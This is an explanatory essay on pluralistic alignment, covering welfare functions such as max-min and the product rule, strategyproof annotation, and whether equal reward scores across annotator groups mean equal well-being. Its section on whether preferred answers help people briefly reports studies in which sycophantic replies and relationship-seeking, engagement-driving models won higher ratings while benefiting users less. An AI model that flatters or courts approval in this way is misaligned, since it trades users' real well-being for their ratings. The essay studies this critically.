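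Groups brought up different subjects. Older people asked about elections and travel more than younger people did, and US participants asked about abortion more than people from any other region. The subject affected which models did well. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, ranked high in conversations about controversial topics but not in unguided ones. Rankings also varied with the choice of raters. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral-7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, and Llama-7B fell seven places among those in Asia. But those regions had at most 118 and 60 participants, and Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings.

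Kirk and colleagues then used different samples of raters to choose one model for everybody, each time taking the model with the highest average rating in the sample. They calculated the "welfare" of several populations under that model, defined as either a population's average rating of the model or how often its members rated it highest in the opening round of a conversation. Both measures rely on ratings of conversations, which may not track well-being.

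Random samples of 10 people were more likely than samples of 100 to pick a model with low average welfare. When all 100 people in a sample were men, or white, or aged 45 and over, people outside the sampled group tended to do worse. In one US result, a sample of 100 white participants appeared to choose better for the population as a whole than a representative sample of 100. Looking only at the overall average would have hidden that non-white participants were worse off under the white sample's choices.

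No choice of sample could satisfy everyone. Even the model that US participants chose most often was the favourite only about 45% of the time when it appeared alongside other models. Kirk and colleagues chose among finished models, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer trains a model on each sample.

### Different raters, one set of prompts

PRISM participants chose their own subjects, so a group's ratings reflect both its preferences and the topics it chose. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI-26), Ali, Zhao and colleagues took all their prompts from one shared set about gender. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate five responses each for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They then trained seven base models on equal amounts of feedback from women and men, from liberals and conservatives,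 and from white and Black participants, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants'. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original responses higher for emotional awareness, so training on their ratings may have corrected the models less.

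The members of each group disagreed a good deal among themselves. Ali and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity in all six groups, where 1 means raters always agree and 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict. A different small sample of women could therefore have supplied noticeably different training data.

How the researchers handled that disagreement mattered more than whose ratings they used. The table uses everyone's ratings and shows the change in toxicity compared with an untrained model.

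| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All of them | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's only | −0.146 |
| Only those on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

The difference between using all the ratings and using the majority's is 0.084, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. Part of the first difference may come from the amount of data, because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses and a rule that requires full agreement discards most of them. But averaging also leaves only one rating per response, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating.

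Other technical choices had effects of a similar size or larger. A five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than a two-point scale. When Ali and colleagues trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity about eight times as much as Group Relative Policy Optimization did. All of these are changes in toxicity scores given by GPT-4o-mini. Ali and colleagues didn't ask women whether they preferred the models trained on women's ratings, so a lower toxicity score doesn't show that any group was better served.

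### Choosing whom to ask

Human labels are expensive, so a developer may have an AI system predict most choices and ask people about only a few. *Who Should We Listen to More?*, from October 2026, uses a welfare function to decide whom to ask. Its method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), starts with a profile of each person, called a persona, and an AI system's prediction of that persona's choice in every comparison. The developer can replace a fixed number of these predictions with real answers.

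A persona's "utility" is the quality of the training data about it: one minus the average squared error of its labels, where a real answer counts as having no error. At each step the method picks the question with the largest estimated gain in welfare, which is roughly proportional to

$$w_i \times s \times (U_i + 0.5)^{\rho - 1}$$

Here $w_i$ is a fixed priority for persona $i$, $s$ is the estimated error that the answer would remove, and $U_i$ is the persona's current utility. The exponent $\rho$ corresponds to $\alpha$ in the power means. At $\rho = 1$ the last factor disappears and the method raises the weighted average. At $\rho = -5$, removing the same error counts 1.56 times as much for a persona with a utility of 0.8 as for one with 0.9.

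The method estimates $s$ by comparing the AI system's prediction $\hat p$ with $\mu$, the average prediction of three other language models. The formula simplifies to

$$s = (\hat p - \mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu)$$

The second term is a noise floor, like the one that affects worst-group loss. Suppose a persona is equally likely to prefer either of two responses, and every model correctly predicts 50%. The AI label can't be improved, but the method treats an answer as removing an error of 0.25. The answer then replaces an accurate 50% with 0% or 100%.

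The experiments used synthetic personas and preferences, with real answers for 20% of the comparisons. The utilities are averages for the African personas, in per cent. The priority group is a random tenth of those personas.

| Method | All personas | Lowest tenth | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real answers | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random questions | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| WAPA, equal priorities, $\rho = 1$ | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
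| WAPA, double priority for the group, $\rho = -5$ | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

WAPA finds bad labels much better than random selection does. The welfare settings matter less. The settings in the last row leave the lowest tenth slightly lower than the plain average does, in this region and in two of the other three, although they are meant to help both the priority group and the worst-represented personas. The priority group receives questions that could have gone to those personas. With equal priorities, moving $\rho$ from 1 to −5 raises the lowest tenth by at most 0.29 points.

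The settings mattered even less after DPO training. The policies trained on WAPA's data closed 75% to 86% of the gap in average predictive accuracy between training on AI labels alone and training on real answers alone, compared with 50% to 59% for the strongest rival method. In the two regions where the researchers varied the welfare settings, no measure of the policies' accuracy on the training personas changed by more than 0.13 points, whereas the advantage over random questions was at least 0.37 points. So most of the benefit came from finding incorrect labels, and very little from the choice of welfare function. Even if the function had worked perfectly, it would have equalized how accurately the data describe each persona, which is a form of fit.

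### Answering strategically

Zhong and colleagues assume that annotators answer honestly, but people who know that the lowest score determines the policy have a reason to appear worse off than they are. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that an annotator can gain by lying under Chakraborty and colleagues' max-min method. In their example, one annotator values two responses at 0.5 and 0.75, and another values them at 0.5 and 0.375. Max-min picks the first response, which gives both annotators 0.5. If the first annotator pretends that this response is worth 0, max-min picks the second response instead, which gives the first annotator 0.75 and the second 0.375.

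Group 1 can do the same in the running example if its worst response still counts as zero and the policy always gives the same response. When its members answer honestly, max-min chooses D, which is worth 1.5 to them. If they answer as though D were worthless, they pick B over D 95% of the time instead of 82%, and max-min switches to B, which is worth 3 to them. They could also keep the same ranking but answer so erratically that all their scores shrink to a third. Max-min then chooses B as well, because the smaller scores make the group look worse off.

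If both groups pretend that everything except their favourite is worthless, all four responses tie at zero. A policy that can mix would then give response A a quarter of the time and C the rest of the time, and each group would really get 1.125, less than it would have got from D. One annotator among thousands can't achieve much this way, so the danger is greatest when a few people or an organization answer for a whole group.

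A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, produce an average welfare only $1/k$ of the best possible. They treat responses as candidates in an election and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which states that if three or more candidates can win, the only deterministic voting rule that nobody can manipulate always picks the same voter's favourite. Suppose ten people each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all ten have the same second choice, worth nearly 1 to everyone. Choosing one person's favourite gives an average welfare of about 0.1, while the second choice would give nearly 1. It also leaves nine people with almost nothing, so it is at least as bad by the max-min standard.

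Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this result by restricting the problem to rewards that can be described as a list of weights on features of a response. They then take the median of the annotators' weights for each feature. If three people's weights on brevity are 1, 2 and 9, the median is 2, and it stays at 2 if the third person claims 900. The average would jump from 4 to 301. Because the method estimates the weights from comparisons, a small incentive to lie remains. It shrinks as annotators supply more comparisons, as long as those comparisons cover every policy a lie could produce.

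The median method assumes that a policy can adjust each feature without affecting the others, which is doubtful for features such as brevity and thoroughness. It also aims for the highest average welfare. If 60% of annotators want short answers and 40% want long ones, the median is a short answer however much the 40% care, so the protection against exaggeration harms the minorities that max-min is supposed to help.

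Wojtowicz and colleagues ask which ways of combining preferences are strategyproof, leaving aside how to estimate those preferences. One way is to reduce each person's preferences to a vote on every question the deployed model will face, so that nobody gains by exaggerating how strong their preferences are. Another is a random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person chosen at random. In the running example, choosing between the two groups at random would make the policy answer A half the time and C half the time. Neither group could gain by lying, but group 2 would average 0.75, compared with 1.3 when both groups report honestly and max-min chooses D.

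Park and colleagues' payment scheme keeps the combining rule. The method chooses the distribution $A$ with the smallest total distance $d$ from the probabilities $P_i$ that people report, and person $i$ then pays

$$c_i = \sum_{j \neq i} d(P_j, A) \;-\; \min_{p} \sum_{j \neq i} d(P_j, p)$$

This is how much further the result is from the other people's reports than it would have been without person $i$. The second sum doesn't depend on what person $i$ reports, so person $i$ wants to minimize the distance from their own true opinion to $A$ plus the distances from everyone else's reports to $A$. The method minimizes that total if person $i$ tells the truth.

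The argument assumes that people care only about the payment and the distance between their opinion and the result, that the chosen formula measures this distance correctly, and that a unit of distance is worth the same amount of money to everyone. Someone must also be able to collect the payments. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could do this through taxes, or that a large company could adjust what it pays annotators. Even honest people pay if their opinions move the result away from what the others want. The charge can therefore fall most heavily on people with unusual preferences, who are often the people a max-min rule is meant to protect.

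## When equal scores would mean equal well-being

Suppose a developer has settled how to normalize the scores, where to draw the groups and whom to ask, and the trained policy gives two groups the same score. The developer would like to conclude that the model does equally well by the people in both. That takes six more premises:

1. Annotators report what they want for themselves, not how they read a guideline or what they think is good for others.
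2. Getting what they prefer makes their lives go better.
3. How consistently they choose shows how much the choice matters to them.
4. A score of zero, and a difference of one point, mean the same for every group.
5. A group's average stands for its members.
6. The responses they rate are what affects their lives.

The premises don't have to hold exactly. If approval overstated the benefit to every group by the same amount, equal scores would still mean equal benefits. The argument fails when a premise is further from true for one group than for another.

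### What annotators are answering

People come closest to reporting what they want for themselves when they rate their own conversations, as the PRISM participants did. Most annotators instead judge replies to strangers' prompts, following instructions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles annotators can play. They can extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to judge. They can provide evidence about some fact, such as whether a reply is harmful or what their community finds offensive. Or they can have authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how the model should behave. None of these roles is the same as saying which reply would be best for oneself.

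InstructGPT is one of Coyne's examples of extension. Its developers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They set a soft cutoff that favoured annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. If one group typically agrees with the researchers 80% of the time and another 70%, such a cutoff removes more of the second group and keeps those who agree most with the researchers. Separate reward models for the two groups would then represent how each group reads the same instructions.

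In a DeepMind project that Coyne classifies under evidence, annotators judged whether a reply broke a rule, such as one against offering financial advice. An annotator who badly wanted financial advice would still have had to mark a reply that offered it as a violation.

Survey answers are even further from what people want from a chatbot. A Mexican respondent who supports using the army against drug traffickers is saying what a government should do. A model that gives the same answer matches that opinion but doesn't bring about the policy, and the respondent might have preferred to hear the arguments on both sides.

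*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) separates welfare preferences, which concern only one's own life, from all-things-considered preferences, which include moral and legal concerns. Elicited preferences, the ones a training method collects, may be neither. In one of the paper's examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Their answers are evidence of their own enjoyment but not of whether they think the model should generate the stories, and they leave out the copyright holders.

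A developer can fix much of this by asking a better question. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), participants ranked six replies to a request for advice by what the person asking would most want to receive right now. In a separate task, the replies were ranked by what was most likely to help in the longer run. Developers could ask people both questions about their own requests. Clear wording matters especially when comparing groups, because if one group takes "better" to mean "what I'd like" and another takes it to mean "what is proper", equal scores measure different things.

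Even a sincere answer to a clear question may not be about the respondent's own life. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines meeting a sick stranger, hoping they recover, and never hearing of them again. If the stranger does recover, Parfit gets what he wanted, but it is hard to believe that his life has gone better.

### Whether preferred answers do people good

The view that well-being consists in getting what one wants appeals to developers because it lets each person judge their own life. Its defenders usually add that only informed preferences count, those a person would have if they knew the relevant facts. Tan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution because it deals with ignorance, but it doesn't deal with wants that have adapted to bad circumstances, a problem for which they cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. Adaptation could easily differ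 between groups. If speakers of a small language have only ever received clumsy answers, they may rate a mediocre one highly, and the max-min rule would then give priority to another group.

The best evidence for the premise is about mood. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that people felt better after talking with a chatbot than after writing in a journal, especially when the topic was negative. It does not establish whether the effect lasts.

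A longer trial suggests that popularity can fade without leaving much behind. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a Llama model to seek a personal relationship with users or to avoid one, and 2,028 UK adults talked with one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth the lead was 4 points. After the month, the two kinds of model had no discernibly different effect on emotional or social health, although 23% of all participants had come to want the AI more while liking it less. A reward model fitted to first-day choices would have favoured the warmer versions. (The health scales covered such things as depression, anxiety and loneliness, so they would miss a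 benefit like a finished job application.)

People may also follow an AI's advice without a lasting benefit to their well-being. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About three quarters of those who discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks later, their well-being was no higher than that of a control group who had chatted about hobbies.

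People can also give higher ratings to responses that benefit them less. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), flattering replies raised people's ratings of response quality by 0.38 and lowered their stated willingness to repair a conflict by 0.53, on the study's rating scales. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) finds that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general.

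People sometimes change their minds when they look back. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed about 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people. The donors had underestimated how often they asked a model to settle personal questions for them, and many were unhappy to find out. In a small pilot reported in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate conversations again after acting on them, and most changes in trust were decreases.

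The natural response is to collect the feedback later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping assistants on the choices of simulated customers. A customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something that lacked a required feature, and otherwise the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. Training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction but pushed average utility below zero, so the average customer would have been better off buying nothing. When customers saw a simulated outcome before giving feedback, satisfaction and utility both rose. This method also did better on both measures in a study with human participants.

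Shopping advice is easy to check, because a product either has the feature or lacks it. For personal advice, *Position* (2026) proposes measuring delayed outcomes, such as regret and progress towards goals, and checking for disparities in whom a model affirms and whom it challenges. Cheng and colleagues found that younger people were more likely to let a model settle personal questions. If this makes young people's approval overstate their benefit more than older people's does, a policy with equal scores for both age groups serves the young worse.

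### A firm taste and an uncertain emergency

Consistent choices may indicate strong preferences, because people hesitate over small differences and not over large ones. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) relies on this idea. In its example, 70% of people prefer a response to the alternative by one point, and 30% prefer the alternative by $M$ points. If $M$ is 10, the response leaves people 2.3 points worse off on average than the alternative. But the 70% pick it 73% of the time and the 30% almost never do, so it wins 51% of the pooled comparisons, and a single reward model recommends it. Increasing $M$ further doesn't change this result. Separate reward models for the two groups would reveal the minority's strong preference.

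This works because Aouad and colleagues assume everyone's choices contain the same amount of random error. They mention in passing that people whose choices hardly vary may care most strongly or may have the most informed opinion, but these are very different reasons to give someone weight.

Suppose one group picks British over American spelling 99% of the time. Another group compares two answers about whether a chest pain needs a hospital tonight. Its members care a great deal but aren't doctors, so they pick the correct answer only 55% of the time. The score gaps are

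$$\log\frac{0.99}{0.01} \approx 4.60 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.20$$

The average rule would accept 22 wrong answers about chest pain in exchange for one correctly spelled reply. The result under max-min depends on which response counts as zero. If it is each group's worse response, the patients have lower scores only because they were unsure, and max-min favors them. If it is each group's better response, the wrong spelling scores −4.60 and the wrong medical answer −0.20, so max-min favors correct spelling.

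A developer could measure the stakes by asking people about trade-offs. If someone would accept American spelling in every reply for a 1% better chance of correct advice in an emergency, that choice shows how much more the advice matters to them. Economists measure utility this way, through choices between gambles, and the method works for people who can't tell which medical answer is right. But it compares two things that matter to one person, so it can't show whether the advice matters more to that person than the spelling does to someone else.

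The premise is most plausible in a narrow domain. Tan and colleagues think a single reward score can be reasonable for tasks such as travel planning or buying groceries, where people readily trade one consideration against another. If both groups compare holiday plans at similar prices, a wide score gap is some evidence of a strong preference.

### A common scale for different lives

Comparisons between responses leave the zero point arbitrary and do not separate the unit from reliability, so they cannot establish a shared scale on their own. Aouad and colleagues assume an "outside option" worth exactly zero to everybody. A developer might use "no reply at all" as this option, which has the advantage of being the same event for every user.

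The model's silence leaves users in different positions, however. Someone with a doctor in the family loses little when the model stays silent about a chest pain, while someone with nobody else to ask may lose a lot. Setting both outcomes to zero makes the scores measure what the model adds to each person's life, so two people can gain the same amount while one remains far worse off than the other.

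Comparisons between people are still possible. Tan and colleagues give the example of a person who finds a face mask inconvenient and another who will become severely ill if the first doesn't wear one. Nearly everyone would give the second person's preference more weight because of what they know about illness and inconvenience. A developer who wants scores that are comparable between groups has to bring in similar knowledge. Tan and colleagues add that any such comparison needs a moral justification, which utility theory alone doesn't supply.

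### Members of a group and life outside the chat

A group average can hide members who get nothing, like half of the divided group 2 under response D. The best defence of averages comes from the political philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which compares representative members of social positions instead of every individual and suggests low income and wealth as one way to identify the least advantaged. Those positions already reflect how well off people are, but membership in a cluster of annotators who like short answers doesn't, so we can infer little about any member's life from the cluster's average. Reporting the scores of each group's worst-served tenth as well as its average would help, if the developer has enough data on individuals.

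The last premise, that the rated responses are what affects people's lives, is plausible for a single important piece of advice that many people will follow, but it fits everyday use less well. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group and met more people in person. Yet 84% of participants used AI mostly for productivity, and some said that without it they had asked other people for help. A person could accurately rate every reply as good and still lose the conversations with colleagues that the replies made unnecessary. Comparing two replies can't reveal this loss, because either reply would replace the conversation.

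Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, likewise found that people's well-being tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used it. This is an association, so people who are doing well may simply use AI differently.

Responses also affect people who never rate them, such as the other person in a quarrel that a user asks for advice about. And annotators rate only a small sample of what a model will write. Halpern and colleagues note that feedback has to generalize to new responses, new prompts and new people, and that the trained policy's behaviour is what ultimately matters.

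A developer could therefore test this directly by randomly assigning members of each group to the max-min policy or an ordinary one for some weeks and measuring their well-being before and after, similar to what Kirk and colleagues did with their versions of Llama. The test wouldn't depend on most of the six premises, but it would be expensive. It would need about 3,100 people in each group under each policy, or roughly 12,500 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that one group gained 0.1 standard deviations more than another.

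### Prioritarian and Rawlsian labels

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. Its classic statement is Parfit's lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1991). "Worse off" there refers to a person's absolute level of well-being, so the view doesn't object to inequality as such. One way to formalize it is to apply the product rule to people's well-being, which is equivalent to maximizing the sum of the logarithms of their well-being. Max-min is the limiting case as the priority given to the worse off increases.

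The product rule in language model training takes the logarithm of something else. Even if the first three premises hold and the groups share a unit, the scores measure what a model adds to people's lives, and the priority then goes to whoever gains least from the model. The following example uses a single scale for well-being:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from policy X | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
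| Gain from policy Y | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Well-being without a model | 8 | 3 | 3 | 24 |
| Well-being with policy X | 9 | 6 | 6 | 54 |
| Well-being with policy Y | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50 |

Max-min and the product rule both pick Y, which benefits the groups equally, when they are applied to gains. Both pick X if they are applied to well-being instead, as a prioritarian would, because group 2 started out worse off. A developer who trained on perfectly measured gains would choose Y and could still describe the method as giving priority to the worst-off.

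The six premises aren't enough to justify the Rawlsian label. Rawls's difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls measured advantage in social primary goods, such as opportunities, income and wealth, which people want whatever else they want. He chose these goods partly to avoid comparing people's satisfaction. The principle also applies to a society's basic institutions, and Rawls wrote in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974) that it isn't meant for small-scale matters such as how a doctor should treat patients.

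Someone could argue that a widely used AI model has become part of those basic institutions, because people increasingly need one to study or find work. But we would then need to compare something like how well the model helps each group get an education or a job. A minimum over log-odds of choice doesn't measure that, even when annotators answer carefully.

The word "welfare" can also mean something further from well-being. In *GTAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) maximize the square root of the product of "user welfare" and "LLM welfare" and call the result social welfare. They fixed the weights for user welfare in advance: 50% for answer quality, 20% for a length score and 30% for a score based on how long the model reasons. The method raised users' satisfaction ratings by 11%, but both welfare terms are quality scores, and the model's includes points for formatting its reasoning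 correctly.

Tan and colleagues offer developers a more modest position that separates the rule used in training from the moral standard it serves. A prioritarian could use max-min over reward scores as a rule of thumb, believing that it tends to help people who are badly off. The choice of rule would then depend on an empirical claim, which evidence about outcomes could show to be wrong.

### An equal say

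Defenders of max-min and the product rule also don't need to mention well-being. They might say that many people share one model, and each should have an equal say in how it behaves. This resembles Coyne's authority role, in which annotators act as a kind of small legislature. Coyne places Ramesh and colleagues' method in this role because they promise equitable performance for all groups. But annotators have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. A developer who claims public authority for a model but selects annotators who agree with the company appears to hand over responsibility while keeping most of the control.

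People have an equal say only if each person has equal influence, and neither rule is designed to ensure that. If the model in the running example can answer only A (group 1's favourite) or C (group 2's), max-min makes it answer C three quarters of the time, even if the groups are the same size.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim at influence directly. Their starting point is a population that splits 51 to 49 between two responses. Ordinary RLHF without a penalty gives the first response every time, and so does Nash learning from human feedback. Population-proportional alignment instead requires, for every response $y_k$,

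$$\frac{\pi(y_k)}{w_k} \ge a$$

where $\pi(y_k)$ is how often the policy gives the response, $w_k$ is the share of people whose favourite it is, and $a$ is a number above 0 and at most 1. At $a = 1$, each response appears exactly as often as people favour it. A second requirement limits what a group can gain by lying. In its strictest form, a group that makes up 10% of the population can never push its favourite above 10%.

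The method needs no group labels, because it defines groups by their favourite response and estimates their sizes from comparisons. The estimates can't be exact, because different populations can produce the same comparisons. If half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits 50 to 50 and nobody has B as their favourite. Every pair also splits 50 to 50 if all six possible rankings are equally common, but then B is the favourite of a third of people. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which population shares are compatible with the comparisons and choose a policy that is at least roughly proportional.

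Proportional influence doesn't use a zero point, a unit or the strength of anyone's preferences, so it doesn't need the third and fourth premises. But it counts only first choices. With two equal groups in the running example, exact proportionality gives the same even split between A and C as a random dictatorship. Always answering B would be better for both groups, but B gets no share because it is nobody's favourite.

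If only A and C are available, the population-weighted product rule matches exact proportionality, giving each option a share equal to its group's share of the population. Once B is also available, the rule can shift to that compromise.

Giving everyone an equal say is also a poor principle for some questions. If 5% of people believe that a vaccine contains microchips, a model shouldn't say so in 5% of its answers. Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions, so that developers can treat annotators' judgments as evidence on matters of fact and give annotators authority only on questions that a representative public ought to decide.

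### Minorities and compromises

Protecting minorities from being ignored requires a minimum score for each group, but scores may differ above that minimum. Max-min provides this protection, and there is a good argument for it when annotators are judging harm. Tan and colleagues point out that the people most directly affected by a harm also tend to know most about it. If most annotators don't recognize an antisemitic trope, pooling their judgements will train a model to repeat it, whereas using the most worried group's rating will not. The quantity to equalize would be the probability that the model avoids what harms each group. Proportional influence wouldn't achieve this, because a group making up 2% of the population could keep the trope out of only 2% of the answers.

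The same rule gives every group a veto, including a group that wants to suppress accurate criticism of itself. If the reason for a veto is that a group knows more than others, the veto should apply only when it does know more, and we can't tell from a reward score when that is.

Finding a compromise that every group can accept is a different aim. At its simplest, it requires only a yes-or-no answer from each group, or each member, on whether they could live with the policy. Suppose both groups in the running example accept any response that scores at least 1. B and D both pass, and this standard doesn't rank them, although the product rule picks B and max-min picks D. To check acceptance, a developer needs ratings on a labelled scale, like those Bakker and colleagues collected, rather than pairwise choices.

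Philosophers usually want more than actual agreement, because people with few alternatives will accept a bad deal. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which Tan and colleagues draw on, requires principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To apply it, a developer would have to weigh each person's complaint against the complaints that every alternative would raise. These complaints concern burdens on individual lives, so this version of the defence still needs most of the six premises.
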